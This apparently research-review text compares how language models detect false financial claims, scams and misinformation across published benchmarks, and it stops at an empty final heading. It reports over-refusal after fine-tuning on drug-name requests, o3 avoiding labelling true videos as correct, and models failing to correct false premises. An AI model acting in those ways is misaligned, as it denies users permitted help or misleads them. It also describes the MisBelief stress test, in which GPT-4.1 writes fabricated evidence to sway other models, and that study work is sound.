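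In the personality scenarios, scores for false claims changed little. Scores for true claims changed more and usually fell, especially when the model played a retail investor or someone who followed the crowd. Scenarios set in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region tended to lower scores, while American ones tended to raise them. For some identities, whether scores rose or fell depended on the role. When the model played an Arab Muslim or a Latino Christian, for example, its scores tended to fall if that person was a retail investor and rise if they owned a company. Larger models' scores generally changed less.

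These shifts are a reason to distrust a verdict when the prompt includes a lot of irrelevant personal detail, but the test has limits. There are only 23 true claims, so changing the verdict on one moves the share of them accepted by more than 4 points. F1 can also stay the same when verdicts change, because a claim the model newly gets right can offset one it newly gets wrong. The scenarios tell the model to be an investor, and a user who mentions their own losses while asking about a claim might affect the verdict differently.

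Every model had an F1 score above 0.85 for false claims and a much lower score for true ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models detect false financial statements reliably and have trouble confirming true ones. The score for false claims does not show reliable detection, because 84% of the claims are false and a program that called every claim false would score 0.91. This imbalance also causes some of the gap between the scores for true and false claims. A model that misjudged 10% of the claims of each kind would score 0.94 for false claims and 0.74 for true ones.

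The claims also vary in how much they could harm someone who believes them. One is about the actor Sylvester Stallone turning down $100 million to advertise a beer, which readers can believe without losing anything. The researchers' guide to what counts as financial also includes an offer of an $80 supermarket coupon for Facebook users who complete a few steps, and scammers can use offers like this to commit fraud. If someone rated each claim for harm, the collection could be used to compare high-stakes and low-stakes claims within finance.

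### How a scam can contain no false statement

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes scam messages that combine professional wording and genuine links with a fraudulent phone number or email address. Such a message might name a customer's bank, link to its real website, say that the bank has blocked a payment and ask the customer to call a number that belongs to a thief. The claim about the payment may even be true, since the fraud depends on the phone number.

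Unlike falsehood, fraud depends on the sender's intent, so the same message can be honest when a bank sends it and criminal when a thief does. Much of a scam message may also not be a factual statement. "Please send the fee today" is a request, and "I will pay you back on Friday" is a promise. A sender's claim to be a widowed engineer working abroad is a factual statement, but a stranger usually has no way to check it.

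The sender's identity, the requested payment method and the reason for urgency matter more. A genuine bank can wait while a customer looks up its number and calls back, but a thief has good reason to discourage this. Thieves also have good reason to ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, because those payments are hard to reverse. None of these signs is conclusive, since real banks send urgent warnings and some honest sellers accept cryptocurrency.

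Even experts often need more than the text to tell whether something is a scam. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators to label 2,742 samples for a benchmark of real scams. The annotators marked 802 samples (29%) as "uncertain", a category for cases that experts could not settle without information such as the sender's address or where a link led.

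Checking the sender's contact details can greatly improve detection of phishing messages, which impersonate an organisation to obtain money or personal information. Adnan and colleagues extended an existing detector to extract phone numbers, email addresses and links and check whether they belonged to the company named in the message. With the same language model in both versions, detection of phishing messages rose from 91.3% to 100%, and the share of legitimate messages recognised rose from 97.2% to 98.5%. The earlier version tended to miss false contact details for less familiar companies. The new version accepted some unwanted advertising as legitimate because the brand and its links were real.

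### Real scams and legitimate messages

Topcuoglu and colleagues collected 1,270 samples from a Reddit forum where people ask if something is a scam, 615 from Google Images, using searches such as "fake delivery SMS", and 857 from paid participants. Many were screenshots, which software converted into text. The samples included 1,295 scams and 645 that were legitimate, or "clean".

The researchers had asked the paid participants for legitimate messages, but the annotators labelled 279 of the participants' 857 samples as scams. Some participants may have ignored the instructions or failed to recognise the scams, and some labels may be wrong. The Reddit samples can include the user's own description, so a model may have read the user's suspicions along with the message.

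Nine models labeled every sample "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". The newest was OpenAI's o1, which the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1. These are the results with the simplest prompt.

| Model | Scams detected | Clean samples recognised | All samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 58% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 33% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 11% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 21% | 51% |
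| Llama 3.2 11B | 92% | 3% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 3% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 2% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 12% | 47% |

Larger models were generally more accurate, but one of the smallest, Llama 3 8B, had the highest detection rate. It caught 99% of scams because it labeled about 96% of all samples as scams. The published figures imply that it flagged at least nine in ten clean samples, so its warnings would be almost useless.

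For the other models, the share of clean samples recognised does not directly give the false-positive rate, because a model could also answer "uncertain". GPT-4o recognised fewer clean samples than Llama 3.1 70B but may have raised fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o called between 20% and 27% of clean samples scams, compared with between 24% and 40% for Llama 3.1 70B. Someone who receives a real message from their bank would probably be better served by "uncertain" than by "scam".

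### How the prompt changed the results

Prompt wording affected some models more than their size did. When Topcuoglu and colleagues added a list of 12 common signs of a scam, such as pressure and unusual forms of payment, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of clean samples instead of 3%, while its detection rate for scams fell only from 96% to 92%. The model may have treated the absence of those signs as a reason to call a message clean.

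With the same list, GPT-4 Turbo detected 92% of scams, up from 83%, and recognised 57% of clean samples, up from 11%. But it correctly identified only 21% of the uncertain samples, down from 53%. Part of the improvement therefore came from giving firm verdicts more often, including on messages that the annotators thought nobody could judge from the text. The list slightly reduced o1's overall accuracy.

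Asking Mistral 7B to argue both sides before deciding led it to call about 92% of the samples uncertain and reduced its detection rate for scams from 59% to 10%. The same approach improved the results of some larger Llama and GPT models and worsened those of others.

When the researchers added ratings of whether a message's links were safe to the prompt, GPT-4o's detection rate for scams fell from 88% to 49%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 83% to 10%. The prompt told models to answer "scam" if a link was unsafe, but not what to do if a scam had no link or a link with a good rating. The models may have treated the lack of a bad rating as evidence that a message was legitimate. A safe link doesn't verify the sender's identity, because a message can link to a company that didn't send it.

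Llama 3.1 70B had the best overall result, 65%, when the prompt included ten labelled examples. Making the answers more or less random had little effect, and no combination of models did better than the simplest prompt. All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, so these scores are more useful for understanding how prompts can backfire than for estimating how many scams a current model would miss.

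### Unfamiliar samples and false alarms

A detector can do well on messages like those in its training data and fail when scammers change their wording. To test this, Topcuoglu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,200 of their labelled samples. BERT correctly classified 59% of a separate test set of 300. When a security company tried it on 59,991 of the company's own samples, accuracy fell to 39%. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training for the task, scored 61% on the researchers' samples and 60% on the company's.

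This is good evidence that a large general model handles messages from a new source better than a small model trained on a narrow collection. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of fraud, because many of the company's samples may have used familiar scripts. The 60% score still means many errors, and it covers all three labels, so it is not the share of scams caught.

A smaller experiment suggests that adding examples of known scams to the prompt can reduce false alarms. Chan and Chan (2026) report in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* that ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages and missed 7.3% of scams. When the researchers retrieved similar confirmed scams and added them to the prompt, those rates fell to 3.5% and 5.8%. If one message in 100 were a scam, the share of correct warnings would rise from about 5% to about 21%.

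Those rates come from a preliminary test with invented scams. The researchers retrieved examples from a collection in which some messages contain the placeholder "FAKE LINK", which a real scam would not contain. If the test messages had similar placeholders, they would have been easier to detect than real scams.

### Romance, lottery and other types of scam

Different types of scam have different textual signs. *Scam Shield*, by Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), reports detection rates for six types. Their system first passes a message to four simple classifiers that are not language models. If they disagree, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on scams classifies the message. The table compares the system's detection rates with those of o1 in the test by Topcuoglu and colleagues, with overlapping labels for romance and lottery scams combined.

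| Type of scam | *Scam Shield* | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 73% | 89% (17 of 19) |
| Lottery | 77% | 92% (24 of 26) |
| Recruitment | 84% | 95% (178 of 188) |
| Finance or investment | 97% | 91% (58 of 64) |
| Pet | 97% | Not listed |
| Loan | 98% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| Online shop | Not listed | 73% (67 of 92) |
| Package delivery | Not listed | 99% (120 of 121) |

Chang and colleagues suggest that their system detects finance, pet and loan scams well because those messages mention payments, lending terms or adoption fees. A romance scam may contain only affection until the sender asks for money. Lottery scams usually mention a large sum, so this explanation fits them less well, but the researchers think ambiguous wording makes them harder to detect too.

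The results for o1 do not show the same pattern. It caught nearly all the lottery scams and 17 of the 19 romance scams, though 19 is too few for a precise estimate. The low rates in *Scam Shield* may therefore reflect that system or its messages more than a general weakness of language models. The romance figure in *Scam Shield* could also come from as few as 26 messages, which would give it a margin of error of about 17 points. The weakest large category for o1 was online shops, possibly because it could not visit the websites that held the evidence.

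The *Scam Shield* figures by type do not measure false alarms. The paper's F1 scores and detection rates imply a precision of exactly 100% for every type, probably because each group contained only scams and the system had no legitimate messages to flag by mistake.

Across all its test messages, the system had a precision of 95% and a detection rate of 85%. The test set included scams rewritten to remove urgent language and sound more professional. But a realistic test also needs legitimate messages that resemble scams. The paper's example of a legitimate "recruitment" message in the training data asks a colleague to confirm a meeting. A program could distinguish that message from a fake job offer by topic alone, whereas a job seeker needs to know which of two similar offers is real.

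The size of the possible loss does not consistently predict which scams these systems detect. A romance scam can take someone's life savings, and Adnan and colleagues cite a French woman who lost €830,000 to a fraudster using AI to pose as Brad Pitt. Fake delivery notices, which o1 detected almost perfectly, often ask for a small fee, though the card details they collect can lead to larger losses. Neither test recorded how much each scam could cost a victim.

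### Why conversations are harder than single messages

Some scams become clear only from the order of events, or from a contradiction between what a stranger says now and what they said a month earlier, because each message could be innocent on its own. For example, a stranger may apologise for texting the wrong number, mention a profitable investment after a few weeks of conversation, then suggest moving to another app, and then offer help opening an account.

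Adnan and colleagues measured how much of a conversation a language model needs to detect a scam. Their benchmark, ConScamBench-278, contains 128 scam conversations, most of them real, and 150 harmless ones. They also used LoveFraud02, which contains 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters. They cut these off before the fraud succeeded, which still left a median of 469 messages per conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged all the conversations.

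| What the model read | Scams detected, ConScamBench-278 | Scams detected, LoveFraud02 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages one at a time | 25% | 7% |
| The last six messages | 61% | 48% |
| The whole conversation at once | 97% | 98% |
| A running summary and recent messages | 98% | 100% |

The single-message detector scored low partly because it was built to look mainly for deceptive links and contact details. Still, the jump in detection from the last six messages to the whole conversation shows that much of the evidence comes earlier. Reading the last 16 messages instead of the last six raised detection on the shorter ConScamBench conversations to only 82%.

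A model given the whole transcript did very well, so length alone does not prevent detection. Timing is the harder problem, because the victim may already have paid by the time there is a full transcript to paste into a chatbot. The system with a running summary could warn during the conversation, and on LoveFraud02 it did so after a median of only six messages.

LoveFraud02 contains no harmless conversations, so it can't show how often that early warning would be a false alarm. On ordinary conversations in ConScamBench-278, the system's false-positive rate was 2.7%. The rate rose to 6.6% on 76 harmless conversations that the researchers wrote to begin like scams. In ten of these, someone texted a wrong number and kept chatting, and the system wrongly flagged two of the ten.

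Recognising a scam is also different from knowing when the danger is greatest. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used victims' reports to reconstruct 11,573 scam conversations. They asked models whether the scammer's next move would enter the final stage, such as a demand for payment. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a moment just before that stage as riskier than an earlier one, so guessing gives 50%.

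Four general language models scored between 63% and 70%. A simple program that used only the number of turns so far scored 78%, and BERT scored 83% after training on the task. The simple program had an advantage because it had learned from other reports how long such conversations usually last. The reconstructed conversations were also short, and real ones can go on for months. Still, the result suggests that a model with broad knowledge of scams may not be able to track how close one is to its conclusion. Sun and colleagues also note that intent is often unclear during the first contact, when even a perfect reader might have no grounds for a warning.

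### What the two kinds of test leave out

Llama 3.1 70B scored 49% on altered financial news and caught 92% of scams. This does not show that it understands fraud better than finance, because a scam message often contains visible warning signs, while an altered revenue figure may contain none. A model could therefore be useful as a first check on a suspicious text message but still be unable to confirm a company's profits without looking them up.

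Detecting false claims and detecting scams also require different information. A company's published accounts can settle a claim about its revenue, but they can't establish whether the person selling its shares is honest. An advert promising a guaranteed monthly return requires checking both the return and the seller. None of these tests had a model look up whether a firm was authorised to sell investments, although that check could settle many real cases.

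These tests also don't rate how much each falsehood could cost or compare costly falsehoods with trivial ones of similar difficulty. For scams, a tester could come close to isolating the effect of stakes by writing the same message with a fee of £2 and a fee of £2,000, and including legitimate requests for the same amounts.

Most of these prompts also ask a model directly whether something is false or fraudulent. A victim who already trusts the sender may instead ask how to pay a customs fee or open a trading account, which assumes the sender is honest. The finance questions in *AdversaRiskQA* had false premises too, but these were about textbook facts rather than a fraudster's instructions. These tests also don't cover chatbots that recommend fraudulent shops or AI agents that act on false payment notices without asking anyone.

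## Why a model catches some false claims and misses others

A model may miss a false claim because its training text contained little about the subject, or because it learned the relevant fact but doesn't use it in its answer. Both can happen with dangerous and trivial claims, and a cause creates a gap in detection between the two groups only if it affects one more often or more strongly. Safety training is the only cause that developers deliberately link to potential harm, and it can make detection better or worse.

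### How often training data covers a claim

Each time a fact appears in its training text, a model becomes slightly more likely to reproduce it. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that factual recall depends strongly on how often a fact appears in training text, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links recall to both topic frequency and model size. Frequency can also make a false claim harder to detect, because a popular rumour may appear far more often than its corrections.

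In Lu and Setiawan's placeholder test, Qwen3-14B accepted far fewer true claims once names, places and dates were hidden, which suggests how much verdicts depend on recall. The model gave a probability of 100% to the true claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but close to zero to the same claim about an unnamed rapper.

Removing information could by itself explain some of that fall, so the researchers gave the same claims to GPT-2-XL, whose training text ended in 2017, before nearly all the events. It accepted more of the true claims with placeholders (69%) than without them (39%). Phi-4, whose training data covers the events, accepted fewer with placeholders (4%) than without them (28%), as Qwen3-14B had. This suggests that the newer models recognised the events from the names.

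GPT-2-XL is a weak control, though, because it had little accuracy to lose. It judged 61% of the original claims correctly, which is worse than calling every claim false. The placeholders also made some claims impossible to check. For example, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name and turned one claim into a statement that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person.

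With the names hidden in the test, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 both called more claims false, so a model does not necessarily miss a false claim when recall fails. Whether it does depends on which verdict it gives by default.

Familiarity also doesn't fully explain how models handle old rumours. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models separated real news from false claims in fact-checkers' archives much better than from newly generated misinformation. For two models, the gap in average credibility ratings between real news and false claims was 1.8 and 1.5 points larger when the false claims came from the archives. But the archived material dates from September 2024 onwards, after the release of all three models that rated it, so they can't have memorised the fact-checks. Removing quotations, attributions and politicians' names made little difference. The archived claims may instead have been easier to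 check.

Equally harmful claims can differ widely in how much has been written to debunk them. Doctors and journalists have spent decades debunking the supposed link between vaccines and autism, while a fraudulent investment offer sent to a few hundred people may have no debunking at all. Testers can run the placeholder test separately on high-stakes and low-stakes claims. If the model's verdicts change much more in one group, it was probably relying more on recall for that group.

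### Claims newer than the training data

A model without search can only infer or guess whether a claim about a new event is true. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest of the models' training cutoffs. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions (23%).

A model's knowledge can be weaker for information published well before its training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy declined steadily as medical guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, possibly because writers have had longer to cite older guidelines. If so, a model could be weak on a treatment guideline published a year before its training ended.

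A model's statements about what it knows do not reliably show where its knowledge stops. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on financial facts and found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021. Its answers still claimed knowledge of facts from the next seven quarters, and its developer's stated cutoff was ten quarters later than the measured cutoff. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap between measured and claimed knowledge was only one quarter.

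*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on about 20,000 Chinese claims from 2017 to 2024 and compared their accuracy on claims from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Average accuracy was 77% on the earlier claims and 70% on the later ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86% to 76%, but in the larger multilingual test by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o did better on the newer claims. The mix of claims probably changed over time in both collections, so neither result shows the effect of the cutoff alone.

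Models lost less accuracy after the cutoff on health claims than on claims about most other subjects. Across the nine models with results for each subject, accuracy on health fell by only 1.5 points. It fell by about 4 points on everyday life, excluding one model that scored an implausible 100% on the older claims. The drop on health may be smaller because new health rumours often repeat old ones. A study by He and colleagues found that models could judge many recent claims by combining facts from before their cutoffs, even when nobody had made the exact claim before.

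This helps less with financial news, which usually depends on recent figures. But celebrity rumours are often just as new, so newness better explains a gap between health myths and financial news than a gap between high-stakes and low-stakes claims.

Training in how to handle uncertainty also matters. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invalid academic citations, compares Google models with similar knowledge cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-positive rate of 59.5% on recent papers, while a Pro model did much better. The paper attributes the gap to differences in training, such as rewarding a model for saying "I don't know".

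To check whether a model misses claims because they are newer than its training data, a tester can plot detection and false-positive rates against the month each claim first appeared. The month when accuracy falls is a more useful cutoff than the date in the developer's documentation.

### Specialist claims and unsettled evidence

Specialist claims may be harder to judge because they can require several facts that rarely appear together, or a distinction that popular articles leave out. In *AdversaRiskQA*, for example, the rate at which models corrected false finance premises was 20 percentage points lower for advanced premises than for basic ones.

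Models also have difficulty when the evidence is unsettled. "No good trial has shown that this supplement works" does not mean that the supplement fails to work, but a model with only two labels has to choose one. Guo and colleagues found that many models misread the statement "There is no conclusive evidence that smartphone use causes brain cancer" as a claim that phones do cause it. More than 60% of the explanations that contradicted the claim under review did so because a model misread a qualifier or negation.

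Evidence can also change. *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a video warning that nonstick pans contain toxic substances that build up in the body. The researchers consider this out of date because manufacturers have changed the materials, but Qwen models accepted it. A cautious specialist might want to know which pans and substances the video means before calling the claim false.

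No good experiment isolates how unsettled evidence affects a model's ability to detect false claims, partly because testers often discard claims that fact-checkers could not resolve. Such claims are probably more common in medicine and investment than in gossip, since people act on treatments and forecasts before anyone knows whether the treatments work or the forecasts are right. That is a guess about frequency, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that models judge claims about uncertain treatments less accurately than uncertain rumours.

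Specialists could test a model by choosing treatments whose effects are unknown and writing three statements about each: the treatment works, it does not work, and trials have not established whether it works. A reliable model would accept only the third. A model that rejects all three is probably doing so just because of their subject.

### Requests that assume something false

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. This can make a model carry out a request even when it has the information to recognise that the request makes no sense. *When helpfulness backfires* (October 2025) is the clearest medical experiment on this.

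The researchers chose 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The drugs ranged from very common to rare in training text. For each drug, the researchers asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write a persuasive letter warning of new side effects from the drug under one name and recommending it under the other. Earlier tests had shown that these models could match the names almost perfectly, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the model didn't know both names referred to the same drug.

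GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrote all 50 letters. The researchers then added permission to refuse, a reminder to recall how the two names were related, or both to the requests. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain request | With permission and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
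| Llama 3 8B | 6% | At least 66% |

Permission to refuse, by itself, raised the refusal rate to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o but hardly affected the Llama models. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o explained the error whenever they refused. Llama 3 8B refused 66% of requests without giving the right reason, so the additions may have made it more likely to refuse without making it better at spotting the error.

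The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B further on 300 examples of these requests with good refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs outside those examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79% of cases and Llama 3 8B in 70%. Their scores on ten general and medical tests barely changed.

However, the extra training also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. Out of 20 such requests, including some about real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers describe this as a good balance, and the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of valid requests could be a serious problem in a hospital, and 20 requests are too few to estimate the rate well.

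This experiment does not link the failure to high stakes. Somebody who followed the letter would take the same medicine under another name, which is fairly harmless unless they took it under both names. The extra training had similar effects on requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so the tendency does not seem specific to medicine.

Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false statements to eight models, first alone and then inside routine tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of them when they stood alone and 10% inside tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99% to 68%, and that of Qwen3.5-Plus, which did best, fell from 99% to 80%.

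The figures for tasks probably overstate how often a model would fail on a single request. The researchers wrote up to ten versions of each task and appear to have counted a statement as uncorrected if the model accepted it in any of them. The tasks also discouraged unrequested comments. But people do give such instructions, and a model that corrected a falsehood every time would have scored equally well in both conditions.

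Chen and colleagues also examined the internal calculations of Qwen3.5-9B. The model assigned the false words about the same low probability whether or not it went on to correct them. Adjusting its calculations in the direction associated with correction raised the correction rate from 0% to 58%. This suggests that the model had the relevant information in many of the cases where it failed to correct a false claim, though the adjustment might also make a model object to true statements.

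Simply rephrasing a claim as a question can make a model less likely to invent supporting facts. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had previously invented such facts. When they reversed each claim to say that the event had not happened, 93% of the replies still contained inventions, and 57% of the explanations switched to supporting the reversed claim. When they asked a question instead, only 14% of the replies contained inventions.

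Models may go along with false claims more often when the stakes are high because of how people ask about them. Someone who has already decided to take a remedy is more likely to ask how much to take than whether it works, so the person at greatest risk may use the wording least likely to prompt a correction. To measure this, a tester can present each claim, true or false, both as a direct question and as an assumption within a task, and see whether detection drops more with the second wording when the claims are dangerous.

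### Authoritative sources

Official bodies are right more often than anonymous accounts, so a model that gives some weight to the source will usually judge claims more accurately. But relying on the source leads to errors when an official account repeats a rumour or a thief impersonates a bank.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 100 false and 100 true videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou. They took the false ones from cases that professional fact-checkers had debunked with evidence such as research papers and national standards. The videos covered health, food processing, farm produce, and household chemicals and appliances.

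Eight models rated each video from 1 (confidently factual) to 7 (confidently misinformation). The researchers converted the ratings into scores from 0, for a neutral or wrong rating, to 100, for full confidence in the right verdict. These scores combine correctness with confidence, so they are not detection rates.

With frames and a transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 71.5, and OpenAI's o3 had the worst, 35.2. Models did better when people had already extracted the main claim. On false videos, they averaged 66.2 when given only the claim and 48.9 when given the video. *RELIANCE* reports a similar drop on whole pregnancy videos. False videos with logical fallacies were slightly harder than those with faulty experiments or invented facts.

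The researchers then added the name of the channel to each extracted claim. The table gives the average scores by type of channel.

| Channel | False videos | True videos |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| Verified individual | 52.1 | 57.2 |
| Verified business | 61.8 | 81.7 |
| Government, state media or non-profit | 36.8 | 71.5 |

The channel names account for only part of the 36-point difference between models' scores on false videos from unverified and official channels. Models did worse on false videos from verified channels even when the names were hidden, so those videos may have contained harder claims. The official group was also tiny, and its scores are consistent with as few as six false videos. Adding the names did shift ratings towards trust for official channels compared with unverified ones.

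The researchers got better evidence by giving each video names taken at random from other videos, then comparing the ratings from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Both models rated a video as more believable when the name came from a true video than when it came from a false one, whether or not the video itself was accurate. Because the content stayed the same, the names must have caused the change.

But showing source names did not reduce detection overall. The average score on false videos was 66.2 without names and 66.1 with them, while the score on true videos rose from 64.5 to 70.0. Hiding every source would have removed some useful information along with the bias.

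Four models rejected false videos more often as the researchers raised the stated number of views from 100 to 10 billion. A herd effect would have made the models more likely to accept the videos, although the paper uses that term for this result. The researchers did not test the same view counts on true videos, so the models may have become more likely to reject any popular video. In the study by Omar and colleagues, an appeal to popularity also made models less likely to accept medical falsehoods.

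Appeals to authority probably matter more in scams and medical advice than in gossip, because a fraudster gains more by posing as a bank or a doctor. The size of the effect is uncertain. In Omar's study, a clinician's endorsement raised acceptance of medical falsehoods by only about 3 points. Testers can present the same true and false claims as coming from a respected source, an unknown person or no named source, then check whether the source changes the model's verdicts more for high-stakes claims.

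### Fabricated supporting evidence

A false claim is harder to reject when it comes with supporting details that the model cannot check. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisBelief, a test built around such details. For the test, GPT-4.1 turned 1,600 real news articles on eight subjects into 4,800 false claims, in easy, medium and hard versions.

GPT-4.1 also wrote three pieces of evidence for each claim. It drafted social media comments implying the claim was true, assessed how authentic each one seemed, and rewrote each one to fix its weaknesses. For a false claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones, the first draft was a comment from someone surprised by the news. After three rounds of rewriting, it was an account of astronomers explaining the danger on Chilean national television.

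The models rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. These are some of the average scores on the hard claims, where a lower score is better.

| Model | No evidence | Draft evidence | One rewrite | Three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
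| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The draft comments had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. After one rewrite, every model in the table scored above the midpoint. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93% across all the models tested. A single piece of rewritten evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85%. The method also worked on false claims from 16 existing datasets.

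Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen-turbo more vulnerable, perhaps because the reasoning built on the evidence instead of checking it. In the table, the evidence raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 1.3 points and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B's by 1.8, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that larger models can be more vulnerable. They based that conclusion on Qwen2.5-72B's higher final score, but its score was also higher before the evidence.

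Some of the increase may also have been reasonable. The prompt told the models to judge each claim from the evidence provided, and two human experts considered 89.5% of a sample of that evidence at least moderately credible. A person who couldn't look up the television programme might reasonably have become less sure too. MisBelief contains no true claims, so it can't test whether models give fabricated evidence more weight than genuine evidence. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 warn GPT-5 about the purpose of the evidence, GPT-5's score on hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, but without true claims they couldn't check whether the warning also reduced trust in genuine evidence.

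The researchers wrote 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and compared the models' answers with and without the false evidence. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 38%, often from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. The researchers had selected claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5, so these rates don't estimate how often advice would change in ordinary use.

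The models found false health claims less convincing than false sports claims, which scored 20% higher on average. Wan and colleagues attribute this to safety training but did not test that explanation. On the hard claims, much of the gap existed before the models saw any evidence, when health claims averaged 1.92 and sports claims 2.33. After the models saw evidence, the averages rose to 3.27 and 3.96. A false health claim may contradict well-known facts, whereas an invented transfer or injury contradicts nothing a model could know in advance.

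Fabricated evidence may be more common for high-stakes claims in the real world, because fraudsters can make money from fake testimonials and account statements. A tester can add equally detailed support to true and false claims at each level of harm. If the added support raises the model's confidence in both by the same amount, the model is responding to how detailed the evidence is rather than whether it is genuine.

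### Safety training and famous health myths

There is good reason to think that high stakes can make models better at detecting false claims. Health organisations and journalists put more effort into correcting dangerous myths than trivial ones, so the training text contains more corrections of dangerous myths. Developers also train models to be careful about medicine, and Kuznetsova and colleagues suspected a similar effect on sensitive political topics.

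The short videos support part of this case. Health was the easiest of the four subjects when the models had frames and transcripts.

| Subject | False videos | True videos |
|---|---|---|
| Health, medicine and lifestyle | 64.3 | 68.8 |
| Food processing and additives | 50.6 | 67.5 |
| Farm produce | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| Household chemicals, appliances and materials | 33.7 | 59.9 |

The models scored highest on both true and false health claims. If they had only been more suspicious of health claims, they should have done worse on the true ones, so better knowledge is a more likely explanation than extra caution. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the health rumours were in the models' training data. But contaminated food and toxic cookware can also harm people, so these results compare familiar subjects with less familiar ones more than high stakes with low.

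Guo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about stakes, writing that models often miss financial scams and health misinformation but give vague, overcautious answers about everyday life. However, they do not report detection rates by level of risk, and their collection has no separate category for finance. In their results, average accuracy was 79% on health and 70% on everyday life. Their observation may be true of the faulty explanations they read but not of claims in general.

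Safety training can also make a model more cautious without helping people tell true claims from false ones. On the short videos, o3 scored 54.0 for false content and only 16.3 for true content, because it avoided labeling anything as correct. That caution might be tolerable for someone considering an unproven remedy, but it would be much less useful to someone checking whether a vaccine appointment is real. The caution extended to all four subjects, so it was not specific to medical danger.

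The argument that models detect false health and financial claims better than low-stakes ones is strongest for famous health myths. It is much weaker for a new scam or an obscure local remedy, especially if the user mentions nothing that sounds medical or dangerous.

Developers of some open models release versions from before and after safety training, and comparing them would help isolate its effect. If training raises detection and false positives together, it has mainly made the model more likely to call any claim false. Researchers could also place the same error in two settings, such as a mistake in converting grams to milligrams in a medicine dose and in a cake recipe. Since both need the same arithmetic, any difference in detection would have to come from the setting.

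### Causes, directions and evidence

| Cause | Effect on detection | Link with stakes | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little coverage in training data | Usually lowers it, but can raise it in models that fall back on "false" | Helps with famous health myths; hurts with obscure remedies and new scams | Strong for recall of facts; moderate for verdicts on claims |
| Claim newer than the training data | Usually lowers it | Greater for financial news than for recycled health myths; gossip is often new too | Strong for lost knowledge; mixed for detection |
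| Specialist subject | Lowers it | Probably more common in medicine and finance | Moderate |
| Unsettled evidence | Unclear; may produce unjustified verdicts either way | Probably more common in medicine and investment | Weak |
| False premise within a task | Lowers it, sometimes sharply | People already acting on a false belief may be more likely to phrase questions this way | Strong for the effect; weak for the link |
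| Authoritative source | Lowers it for falsehoods from trusted sources | Probably more common in scams and medical advice | Moderate for the effect; weak for the link |
| Fabricated evidence | Lowers it | Affected health less than sport in MisBelief; fraudsters may use it more | Strong that it raises belief; weak for the link |
| Safety training | Can raise it through caution or lower it through abstention | Developers aim it at sensitive subjects | Weak, because few tests separate caution from knowledge |

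## Reducing the errors that cost most

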